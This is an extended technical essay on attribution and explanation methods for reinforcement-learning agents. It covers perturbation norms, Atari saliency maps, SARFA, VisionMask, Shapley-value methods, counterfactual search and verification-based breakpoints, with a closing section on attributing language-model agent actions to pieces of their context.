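Even when the output is a single number, an explanation may need a norm to combine many small parts of the input. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that carry out household tasks in a simulated home. The agents receive a camera image, written instructions and their previous action, and the paper examines how much each contributes to the next action.

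The method uses only the output for the most likely action, which is a single number and needs no norm. Inside the network, each of the three types of input is a long list of numbers. The method multiplies each entry by the slope of the output with respect to that entry, reduces each list of products to one number with the L2 norm, and converts the three results to percentages.

Jain and colleagues defend L2 as a compromise. L∞ ignores all entries but the largest, while under L1 many insignificant entries can add up to a high total. L2 includes every entry but gives little influence to those near zero. In an invented example, the instructions have 100 entries of 0.1 each and the previous action has 4 entries of 0.4 each. If only these two inputs are counted, the instructions get 86 per cent of the weight under L1, 56 per cent under L2 and 20 per cent under L∞.

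The argument for L2 is reasonable but not decisive. Many small effects can add up to a large one, and L2 reduces them whether or not they are noise. Jain and colleagues also treat the length of the lists inconsistently. In the main text, they decline to divide by the number of entries so that the result reflects how much of the network the designers gave to each type of input. In the appendix, they say that a fair comparison between policies with lists of 128 and 768 entries would need scaling by length. To score individual words in the instructions, they switch to L∞, the largest absolute value.

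Jain and colleagues found large differences between agents. One policy relies much more on the image than on the instructions or the previous action, and another slightly favours the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that such methods may be sensitive to how one combines the entries, but they don't report the percentages under L1 or L∞, so it is unclear which of these differences depend on L2.

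No published experiment seems to change only the norm in an agent's action scores and check whether the features keep their order. The closest comparison is *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), which tests five saliency methods on game-playing agents. It traces differences between them to the kind of perturbation and to whether a method explains the value of an action or of the whole state, and its conclusions don't mention the norm. Wang and colleagues could run the missing experiment for every step of their landing with little extra computation, because once they have stored the agent's output before and after each perturbation, they can compute all three norms without running the agent again.

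## Atari agents and the choice of perturbation

Each of the lander's eight state variables is meaningful on its own, but an agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives thousands of brightness values, and a single pixel carries almost no information. Researchers therefore alter one region of the image at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. Repeating this across the image produces a saliency map, with one score for each location.

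This is still a plain perturbation, but a single number δ no longer describes it. The experimenter has to choose the region's size and shape and what to put in its place.

### Blurring a region

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the region. Their agents receive frames of 80 by 80 pixels, and the perturbed frame mixes the original with a blurred copy:

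perturbed frame = original × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M

M is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades towards 0 around it, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the perturbation at every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 perturbed frames for one decision.

They prefer blur to the older technique of covering the region with a grey square, because a square adds its own edges and colour. For example, a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong instead makes its position less certain.

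However, how much a blur changes the image depends on what it covers. A ball a few pixels wide almost disappears, while the inside of a large area of one colour doesn't change at all. Such an area scores zero even if the policy depends heavily on its colour. The braking car's zero scores were ambiguous in the same way.

The blur also affects only the current frame, and these agents have a memory of earlier ones. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They explain that the ball moves predictably, so the agent doesn't need to see it in every frame. That seems right, but then a low score for the ball doesn't show that the agent could play without it. Blurring the ball in a run of consecutive frames would test whether it could.

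### The squared score

The score for a location is half the squared L2 norm of the change in the policy's outputs:

score = ½ ‖ outputs for the original frame − outputs for the perturbed frame ‖²

The outputs are logits, the numbers that the network computes just before softmax turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. However, adding 1 to each of four logits gives a score of 2 even though it leaves every probability unchanged.

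Squaring doesn't change the ranking of the locations, because the larger of two positive numbers also has the larger square. It does widen the gaps between them. Suppose that blurring three objects in Breakout changes the logits by 3, 2 and 1 in L2 length:

| Object | L2 length | Share | Half the square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Paddle | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.29 |
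| Bricks | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The ball's weight goes from three times the bricks' weight to nine times, although the agent's responses are the same. On a map scaled to its brightest point, the bricks would drop from a third of full brightness to a ninth and might not be visible.

Squaring the responses is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if each score comes from one perturbation. If two perturbations of one region give responses of 3 and 0, and two of another give 2 and 2, the second region has the higher average response (2 against 1.5) but the lower average squared response (4 against 4.5).

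Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents whose cues they already knew. They added pixels at the top of the frame that encoded an expert agent's move, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level and looked alike in play, but the maps showed that the first kind relied on the hint pixels. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5 per cent judged the control agent's strategy more robust without the maps, and 58.1 per cent did with them. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue the agent uses, though the test was an easy one because a blur easily removes small isolated pixels.

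### SARFA

A norm over all the outputs counts changes unrelated to the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so a score based on this norm marks it as important. A black pawn on c6 also gets a high score, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, even though the value of the chosen move doesn't change.

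Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has three steps. It first converts the Q-values of all actions into shares with softmax and takes the drop in the chosen action's share:

Δp = share of the chosen action before − share after

As with the lander's probabilities, a change that all actions share cancels. The second step leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the remaining ones before and after the perturbation, and compares the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it equals 0 if they are identical. SARFA turns it into a similarity K between 0 and 1:

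K = 1 ÷ (1 + KL divergence)

The last step combines the two numbers by their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

SARFA score = 2 × K × Δp ÷ (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent has four actions with Q-values of 3, 2, 0 and 0 and takes the first. Three perturbations give these scores:

| Effect of the perturbation | Half the squared L2 norm | Drop in the chosen Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
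| All four Q-values fall by 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen one falls by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Only the third one rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The squared norm ranks the first perturbation highest, although that perturbation can't affect the agent's choice of action. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues uses the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, which doesn't distinguish the first perturbation from the second. Subtracting the average change, as suggested for the lander, would bring the first perturbation's score to zero but leave the other two equal, whereas SARFA gives all three different scores.

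Nearly all of this separation comes from Δp. Setting K to 1 would raise the third perturbation's score only from 0.21 to 0.22. When one number is much smaller than the other, their harmonic mean is close to twice the smaller one, so K has little effect until it is about as small as Δp. In the third row, that would require a KL divergence above 7. Puri and colleagues nevertheless report that combining K and Δp agreed with chess experts better than using either alone.

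SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, the agent would make the same choices, but the second score would rise from 0.63 to almost 1 and the third would fall from 0.21 to about 0.0001. The softmax temperature discussed for the lander is fixed at 1 here, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature.

### How well SARFA did on chess

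Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty fairly strong players, either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess engine.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Squared norm | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in the chosen Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

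Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, so a poor explanation seems to have been harmful. But the paper's text doesn't match the table. It describes the maps in the last row as marginally better than no map. It also claims that SARFA reduced solving time by 31 per cent over existing approaches, but the table implies 6 per cent against one and 34 per cent against the other.

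In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece had a 92 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Removing one unimportant piece from each position left the AUC at 0.92. Both tests measure whether the maps help people or agree with them. A map could do well on both without being faithful to the engine, because Stockfish might find the right move by relying on pieces that no expert would mark.

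Puri and colleagues also point out that removing pieces can't show the importance of empty squares, which often matter in chess. To measure that, one would have to add pieces.

### A benchmark on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tests the maps against the agent instead of against people. The researchers trained deep Q-networks on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods:

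- Occlusion Sensitivity covers square patches with one colour and records the chosen action's Q-value.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blur and squared norm of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA can use either blurred or black circles.
- RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the results for each pixel.
- LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, blacks out combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

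The settings for each method were chosen by testing 4,918 combinations on ten representative states and keeping the best one that needed no more than about three seconds per map. This time limit often excluded the most faithful settings. For example, occlusion with a single-pixel black patch scored 6.76 on the combined measure of fidelity, against 2.33 for a patch two pixels wide, but the single-pixel maps took 11 seconds each.

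The main test is an insertion metric. It starts from a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the image, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly, so the area under its curve should be large. The researchers covered the frame with either black or random noise, and measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state.

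No method did well in every version of the test. When the cover was black, Occlusion Sensitivity was generally strong for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but both did poorly with random noise. Both had used black in making their maps, so the researchers ran them again with grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blur for SARFA. These are the averages over 1,000 states of Pac-Man:

| Map | Output tested | Test with black cover | Test with random cover |
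|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA, black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

In Pac-Man, changing the patch colour from black to grey moved Occlusion Sensitivity from far above a random map to below it on one test, and from below it to above it on the other. The agent, the states and the score formula were the same. The results vary a lot between states, with a mean of 3.08 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and in Breakout the grey patches brought no improvement on the random test, but the reversal in Pac-Man is too large to ignore. A map made with black patches shows where the agent is sensitive to black patches, and may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to anything else.

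The second test checks whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. Maps that depend on learning should change a great deal. Most did, but the Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the decision.

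Two variants showed why. Using black circles instead of blur made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action's output, instead of the squared norm over all outputs, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. This result supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues and, unlike the chess studies, doesn't rely on human judgement.

The SARFA results need checking because the benchmark's appendix defines K as the KL divergence instead of 1 ÷ (1 + KL divergence). Under the appendix's definition, a perturbation that lowers only the chosen action's Q-value would score zero, when it should score highly. This may only be a misprint, and the published code would settle it.

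### States the agent never met in training

A blurred patch can also look like an object. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target using a camera image. For some agents, they randomly changed the colours and textures of the scene during training. This is called domain randomisation, and it prepares an agent for the different appearance of the real world. When they applied the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, with an unsquared L2 norm, some agents confused the blurred location with the target.

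In such a case, the score is high because the perturbation added a false target to the picture, and the region's original content may have been irrelevant. Dai and colleagues regard this as a failure of the explanation method and not necessarily of the agent. The response to a patch always combines the effect of removing the original content with the effect of adding the patch, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Pasting the same patch over a part of the scene that clearly doesn't matter would give some idea of the patch's own effect.

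Wang and colleagues' objection to impossible states applies here too, because training shapes a network's outputs only for the kinds of images that occur in training. For a frame with a smudge in the middle, the output could be almost anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, decided against LIME for Atari agents partly because its random perturbations may produce states that can't occur in the game.

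Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with a patch from an average image. They averaged the frames from many runs and filled a circle of radius five pixels with the same region of the averaged image. The patch shows roughly what is usually at that location, and the maps had fewer artefacts.

The average image works well for a fixed camera, where the table and the floor stay in the same place. In a game with scrolling scenery, the average would be a smear that looks no more natural than a blur. Using the average also changes what the score means, because blurring the target makes its position less certain, while the average image nearly removes it. Every training episode had a target, so unless the arm sometimes hides it from the camera, even a seamless removal can produce a frame unlike the frames the agent saw in training.

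### Learning a mask

The methods described so far date from 2021 or earlier, and all except RISE and LIME alter one region at a time. If either of two enemies is enough to make the agent jump, covering only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that such maps are unfaithful because they miss these joint effects. If one keeps only the highlighted regions, the agent often takes a different action.

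Their method, VisionMask, trains a second neural network to produce the map. For each possible action, this network outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with a reference, usually the background of the game. The training favours masks with four properties:

- The pixels kept for the chosen action lead the agent to that action.
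- The pixels kept for other actions don't.
- The pixels left out give the agent no reason to prefer any action.
- The mask covers only a small part of the image.

The agent doesn't change during this training, but each agent needs its own mask network. Zuo and colleagues trained mask networks for three Atari games on 8,000 recorded decisions per game.

Their first measure of fidelity is how often the agent takes the same action when it receives only the masked image. The table below includes Explainer, an earlier method that also learns a mask but was designed for image classifiers.

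| Game | Blur with squared norm | SARFA | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 16.9% | 92.2% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 44.8% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 46.1% | 42.4% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.1% |

VisionMask also had the best insertion score in all six games and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros. The deletion score measures how quickly the action's probability falls as the top-ranked pixels disappear. Zuo and colleagues report the same figures in the 2025 IJCAI version.

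The comparison favours the learned masks, because they are trained to do exactly what the first measure tests. The older scores rank regions and weren't designed to serve as masks. A high percentage also doesn't show that a mask is good, since a mask that kept the whole image would reach 100 per cent. RISE gets 80.5 per cent in Super Mario Bros with a map that is almost uniform. The insertion scores are better evidence. On these, the learned masks have a large advantage over the next best method in Super Mario Bros (67.6 against 49.0) but a negligible one in highway driving (25.8 against 25.6).

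VisionMask doesn't avoid the choice of perturbation. According to the appendix, the insertion and deletion tests fill in missing pixels with the same reference that the masks use, so the tests share the method's own perturbation, as the black-on-black tests did in Pac-Man. Zuo and colleagues tried four references in Super Mario Bros:

| Reference | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
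|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5 | 20.4 |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7 | 16.8 |
| Average colour | 97.6% | 54.5 | 18.2 |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9 | 25.0 |

The background reference scores better on insertion and the black reference on deletion. If the reference changed in the tests as well as in the masks, the rows come from different tests. The masked images are also far from anything in the agent's training, so the mask network could learn to leave a shape that happens to trigger the right action, whether or not the same pixels matter in the full image.

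Zuo and colleagues partly address this by removing single objects that the mask highlights. In one scene, Mario moves left to avoid a piranha plant, but when they remove the plant, he jumps to the right. Removing the plant is again a plain perturbation, but it takes out a whole object and leaves a natural-looking background, so the result is easier to trust than a response to a blur.

The masks also depend on the user's limit on their area. Raising this limit from 0.1 to 0.4 of the image lowered a measure of mask concentration from 79.0 to 48.1, but the agent still took the same action in about 96 per cent of cases and the insertion score stayed at 57.0. Masks that highlight quite different amounts of the screen can therefore be equally faithful by the last two measures.

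## Changing several variables at once

Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and its agent brakes if either reports an obstacle. When both do, switching off one report leaves the other, so the car still brakes. Both sensors therefore score zero, although their reports are the only reason for braking. The same problem arose in the Atari example, where covering only one of the two enemies changed nothing. A different δ, norm or normalisation can't correct these scores, because the action changes only if both reports change together.

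### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this problem because they also count what a feature adds when other features are missing. In the example, we start with neither sensor reporting an obstacle and add the two reports in some order. The first report makes the car brake, so it contributes 1, and the second contributes 0. Each sensor comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

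In general, let v(C) be the output when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all sets C that don't contain i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. A one-at-a-time perturbation measures only the last of these differences, in which the agent already knows everything else.

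Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a law, so a party makes the difference exactly when it joins second. Each party has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sums of the separate scores. The zero condition doesn't follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues claim it does. Dividing the total equally among all features meets the other three but gives a share even to a feature that never contributes. Their uniqueness result still holds because it assumes all four conditions.

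Shapley values can also be the same for two agents whose one-at-a-time scores differ. Suppose the agent brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle. The first report contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each sensor again gets ½. Changing either sensor alone would stop this agent from braking but would not affect the original one, so the one-at-a-time scores are 1 and 1 for this agent and 0 and 0 for the original.

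### What SVERL divides up

Beechey and colleagues' framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), can explain an agent's behaviour, a prediction or an outcome. Behaviour is the probability of an action, and a prediction is an estimate of the total future reward. An outcome is the reward the agent would actually collect if it lacked some features whenever it was in this state but saw all features in every other state.

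A game of noughts and crosses shows why predictions and outcomes need separate explanations. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game is a draw. The predicted reward is therefore zero in every position, and no square contributes to that prediction. But in a position where the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two squares contribute most to the outcome, because the agent would lose if it didn't see them and failed to block.

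The signs of the weights can differ too. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue makes its next guess, BA, more likely and improves its result, but it lowers the predicted reward. A clue of zero would have led to a higher predicted reward, because only BB would have remained.

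To calculate v(C), SVERL has to define what the agent does when it doesn't know some of the features. It takes the states that the agent visits and that agree with the known features, and averages the policy's output over them according to how often they occur. In one example, an agent moves clockwise around four squares and observes the number and colour of its square. On square 3, which is green, it moves north. Without either feature, the probability of north is 0.25. The number alone raises it to 1. The colour alone raises it only to 0.5, because square 4 is also green and the agent moves west from there. The Shapley values for north are

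number: ½ [(1 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.625

colour: ½ [(0.5 − 0.25) + (1 − 1)] = 0.125

The colour also adds 0.125 to the probability of west, which the agent never chooses on square 3. The number contributes −0.375, which outweighs this.

For continuous actions, SVERL divides the policy's average action among the features. Beechey and colleagues don't work through an example because one would have to estimate how continuous features vary together, but the braking car is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it observes only its remaining distance and its velocity, accelerates at e for the first half of the run, and brakes at −e for the second. Its average action is 0. The remaining distance determines the action, but knowing only the velocity leaves the average at 0, because the car passes through each speed once while accelerating and once while braking. At step 100, the remaining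 distance therefore gets a Shapley value of e and velocity gets 0.

The perturbation scores at step 100 were all zero, whereas the Shapley value identifies the feature behind the acceleration. But it stays at e until the switch and then drops to −e, so it does not show beforehand that the car is about to brake. The Shapley value compares the action with the car's average behaviour, while a perturbation score compares it with the action in a nearby state.

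Over the whole run, the values of e and −e average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to an action's probability, or to a prediction, always average to zero over the states the agent visits. A simple average therefore can't summarise how important a feature is to the agent overall.

### What it costs to fill in missing features

SVERL has no δ, but its results depend on the method used to fill in missing features. In the road-sign example described for the lunar lander, direction and distance get equal credit, although the car follows only the direction. The distance gets credit because, on this route, the sign that shows 10 miles always points right.

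One could instead draw the missing features independently of the known ones. A 10-mile sign would then point left as often as right, so direction would get a weight of 0.5 and distance a weight of 0. No 10-mile sign on the route points left, so the trade-off is the same as between plain and counterfactual perturbations.

Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over states that occur, partly because neural networks usually use every input at least slightly, so a score of exactly zero would seldom be meaningful. But if a network uses the distance only slightly, the distance should get slight credit, not half.

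The weights also depend on the route. In the example with two sensors, suppose the sensors always agree and the car brakes in 10 per cent of the states it visits. Averaging over those states gives each sensor a weight of (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. In city traffic where the car brakes half the time, each gets 0.25. The agent and the decision are the same, but braking is more common in the city, so there is less to explain.

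The calculation also takes a lot of computation. A policy with n features has 2ⁿ sets to consider, or 256 for the lunar lander, and each requires an average over many states. By comparison, perturbing each of the lander's features up and down takes at most 16 extra runs of the policy. Beechey and colleagues treat a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation. Larger problems would require sampling the sets and the states. They outline how to do this but don't test it.

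Even correct Shapley values are easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates and then discussed the swapped values. They attribute the misreading to considering only some of the differences that a Shapley value averages. This suggests that a plausible explanation of the values is weak evidence that they are correct.

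### Why one action and not another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply Shapley values to a comparison. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values divide up the difference in value between the best action and an alternative:

v(C) = Q(best action) − Q(alternative), for an agent that sees only the features in C

In one of their grid worlds, the agent does best by moving right. From the top left corner, the value of moving right splits into 3.2 for the row and 7.8 for the column. The value of moving up, which leaves the agent where it is, splits into 3.2 and 5.8. The row contributes the same amount to both, so the column accounts for the whole difference of 2.0. This makes sense, since moving right changes only the column. When the best action was explained separately, however, the row received almost 30 per cent of the total.

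The split between row and column depends on the alternative action. Moving down is worth about the same as moving up, but the comparison with moving down gives −1.1 for the row and 3.1 for the column. Shi and colleagues therefore also report an average over all the alternatives, which here is −0.4 for the row and 2.4 for the column. Reproducing these averages requires dividing by the three alternatives, as in their table, rather than by all four actions, as in their formula.

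In the constructed example where the reward was 100·S₂ + a·S₁, this method removes S₂, as subtracting the two Q-values did before. When the two features are independent and average zero, the method assigns the whole difference, 2·S₁, to S₁. This weight is 1 at S₁ = 0.5 and 0.01 at S₁ = 0.005, where the decision is very close. The perturbation score of the same difference is 2 in both states because it measures how fast the difference changes rather than its size.

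To find v(C), Shi and colleagues train a separate policy for each set of features. Beechey and colleagues object to retraining in general, because training may not converge when the agent sees too little. The new policy may also be very different from the original, especially if the original was suboptimal. Suppose an agent reads only one of two identical sensors. A new agent with only the other sensor would learn to brake just as well, so the two sensors would share the credit equally. The weights would therefore measure how useful each sensor is for the task rather than how the original agent uses it. It seems better to apply SVERL's averaging to the difference between the original agent's Q-values, which needs no retraining.

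Some of the published numbers are also hard to interpret. If v is zero for the empty set, as Shi and colleagues assume, the contributions should add up to the best action's lead. In their two examples with a simulated taxi, the contributions to the best action's average lead add up to about −1.5 and −1.1. That lead can't be negative, because the best action can't be worse than the average alternative. Either v isn't zero for the empty set in these examples, or the calculation omits part of the reward. A second version of their method would omit part of the reward, because it compares only the values of the states that the actions lead to.

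### The smallest change that alters the action

Instead of choosing a change and measuring the response, one can look for the smallest change that produces a different action. In the example with two sensors, this separates the two agents that Shapley values couldn't tell apart:

| | Brakes if either sensor reports | Brakes only if both report |
|---|---|---|
| Score for changing one sensor | 0 for each | 1 for each |
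| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Sensors that must change | 2 | 1 |

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) carries out this search exactly for agents with discrete states. It measures the distance between two states by adding the absolute differences of the numerical features (the L1 norm), plus 1 for every categorical feature that differs. For example, moving a taxi two squares counts as 2, and so does changing both its passenger's location and the destination.

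The search starts from the actual state and runs the policy on every state one unit away. If the action stays the same, the search continues to that state's neighbours, and if it differs, the search records the state and doesn't continue from it. The states reached with the original action form the robustness region, and the nearest recorded states are the minimal counterfactuals. The search finds every nearest counterfactual because each earlier state on a shortest path to one is closer to the start and must therefore have the original action.

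Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a simulated taxi with 500 possible states. The agent observes the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. They compared three versions of the agent at different stages of training:

| Correct action | Untrained | Half trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the passenger | Drives north, region of 9 states | Correct, region of 3 | Correct, region of 3 |
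| Drive south to the passenger | Not reported | Drives north, region of 1 | Correct, region of 125 |

They conclude that training shrinks the regions of actions that require precision and enlarges those of navigation actions. This is plausible, since a pickup is only right in one place, but one state of each kind is weak evidence. Both comparisons of size are also between regions of different actions, because the less trained agents chose the wrong action.

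The size of a region is also a poor indicator of how close the decision is to changing. The region of 125 states covers many passenger locations and destinations, but moving the taxi one square is enough to make the agent drive west. The nearest change is therefore at distance 1, the same as for the pickup, whose region has three states.

A small region is also ambiguous. For the pickup, Elashkin and Grumberg take it as a sign of precision. In MiniGrid, a game in which an agent crosses a small room to reach a goal, they take a region of two states as a sign that the agent's decision to move forward is brittle. One has to know the task to decide which reading is right, because the size of the region alone doesn't distinguish them.

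The search also includes states that can't occur, since only 404 of the taxi's 500 states are reachable. The pickup region covers three of the four destinations, so switching to the fourth must change the action and is a minimal counterfactual. The fourth destination is presumably the passenger's own location, where no ride would be needed. If so, this counterfactual is a state the agent never trained on.

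Exact search becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous variables into ten levels would give four million states, counting the two legs. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version of the search that stops at the distance where it finds the first change, which helps if the nearest change is close. The width of the levels would be a choice, like δ.

### Breakpoints in continuous features

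*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses a tool called Reinfier instead of a fixed grid. Reinfier uses formal verification, in which a program either proves that a statement about a neural network is true for every input in a given range or finds an exception.

To score a feature, Reinfier checks whether the output can change when that feature varies by up to ε in either direction and the others stay fixed. If the output can't change within one range, it can't change within a narrower one, so the tool can use binary search to find the breakpoint, the ε above which the output can change. The feature's importance is 1/ε at that breakpoint.

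For the braking car, the importance of the remaining distance is one divided by the distance to the threshold. With distance measured as a fraction of the road, the importance is 2 at the start, 2.2 at step 100 and 5.6 at step 250. It rises steadily towards the switch, while the perturbation scores are zero at all three points. The check also covers every value in the range, so it detects an action that changes and then changes back within ε.

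When the output is a continuous number, almost any perturbation changes it a little, so one has to choose a tolerance, the smallest change that counts. For a small tolerance and a smooth policy, ε is approximately the tolerance divided by the slope. In the irrigation example with a tolerance of 0.01, ε is 0.0166 for humidity and 0.0047 for radiation. This makes radiation 3.5 times as important as humidity, the same ratio as with the raw scores. Breakpoints therefore add little for smooth policies but a lot for policies with thresholds.

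Yang and colleagues applied Reinfier to Aurora, an agent that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora observes latency inflation (how fast delays are growing), the current delay relative to the minimum, and the ratio of data sent to data received. At four test inputs, latency inflation needed by far the smallest perturbation. The order of the other two features depended on the input. The order changed little across tolerances from 1 to 0.001.

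Latency inflation was zero at all four inputs, and Yang and colleagues suggest that even a slight departure from zero might signal an unstable network. The comparison also has the same unit problem as raw scores, because they measure ε in each feature's own units. Their other tests let the send ratio go up to 100, so a perturbation of 0.1 is tiny for the send ratio but may be large for latency inflation.

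If Reinfier varies one sensor at a time, it also gives both sensors of the first car an importance of zero. But it can vary a group of features together, and the pair of sensors does have a breakpoint. The user has to think of that group or try many groups.

### Which change is smallest

When several features can change at once, the norm determines which change is smallest. Suppose an agent would act differently if the first feature moved by 3 standard deviations, or if two features moved by 2 standard deviations each. The first change is smaller under the L1 norm (3 versus 4), but the second is smaller under the L2 norm (about 2.83 versus 3).

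| Norm | Size of (3, 0) | Size of (2, 2) | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 4 | (3, 0) |
| L2 | 3 | 2.83 | (2, 2) |
| L∞ | 3 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The explanation includes only the first feature under L1, but both features under L2 and L∞. The two changes are close in size under L2, and the result would reverse if the second change were (2.5, 2.5), which has a size of 3.54. A change of (t, t) is smaller than (3, 0) under L1 if t is below 1.5, under L2 if t is below 2.12, and under L∞ if t is below 3.

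Between the changes (3, 0) and (2, 2), Elashkin and Grumberg's distance would select (3, 0), while the Euclidean distance that Yang and colleagues use to report the nearest counterfactual would select (2, 2). In one case where the agent Aurora was about to raise its sending rate sharply, Yang and colleagues found that changing its three features by up to 0.40, 0.90 and 0.92, a Euclidean distance of 1.35, could make it lower the rate instead. A weight for any single variable would not show how far the three features have to move together.

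The best norm depends on what might cause the change. L∞ suits several sensors that can all be off by up to the same amount at once. L1 suits cases where every unit of change counts the same, whichever feature it affects. None of the three norms accounts for features that usually move together. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, a joint change of (2, 2) is much less unusual than (3, 0). The Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlation, is 2.1 for the joint change and 5 for the single one.

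A nearest change also leaves out other changes that are only slightly further away. If changing a third feature by 3.1 could alter the action, that feature wouldn't appear in any of these explanations, although it matters almost as much as the first. Single-variable weights at least give every feature a number, and for a smooth policy such as the irrigation controller, they also show how much the action moves before any threshold matters.

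## Language-model agents and the removal of context

The agents discussed so far observe a fixed set of variables or pixels. An agent built on a large language model reads a text history that grows as the agent works. This history contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and memories, the agent's earlier reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine, and the results of those calls. The action is also text, for example a call that issues a refund. The features to be weighted are pieces of the history.

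A message has no numerical value to raise by 1 per cent, so there is no natural δ. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists three interventions in use: deleting an event, replacing it and neutralising it. One can also reword a message. The response is usually the change in the action's log-probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An action's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

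If deleting a message lowers the probability that the agent issues a refund from 0.60 to 0.30, the log-probability falls by 0.69. A fall from 0.06 to 0.03 gives the same score, because the probability halves in both cases. This change is a single number, so the choice of norm no longer matters. But the score is not divided by a perturbation size δ, so deleting a five-word message and deleting a five-page document are treated as steps of the same size.

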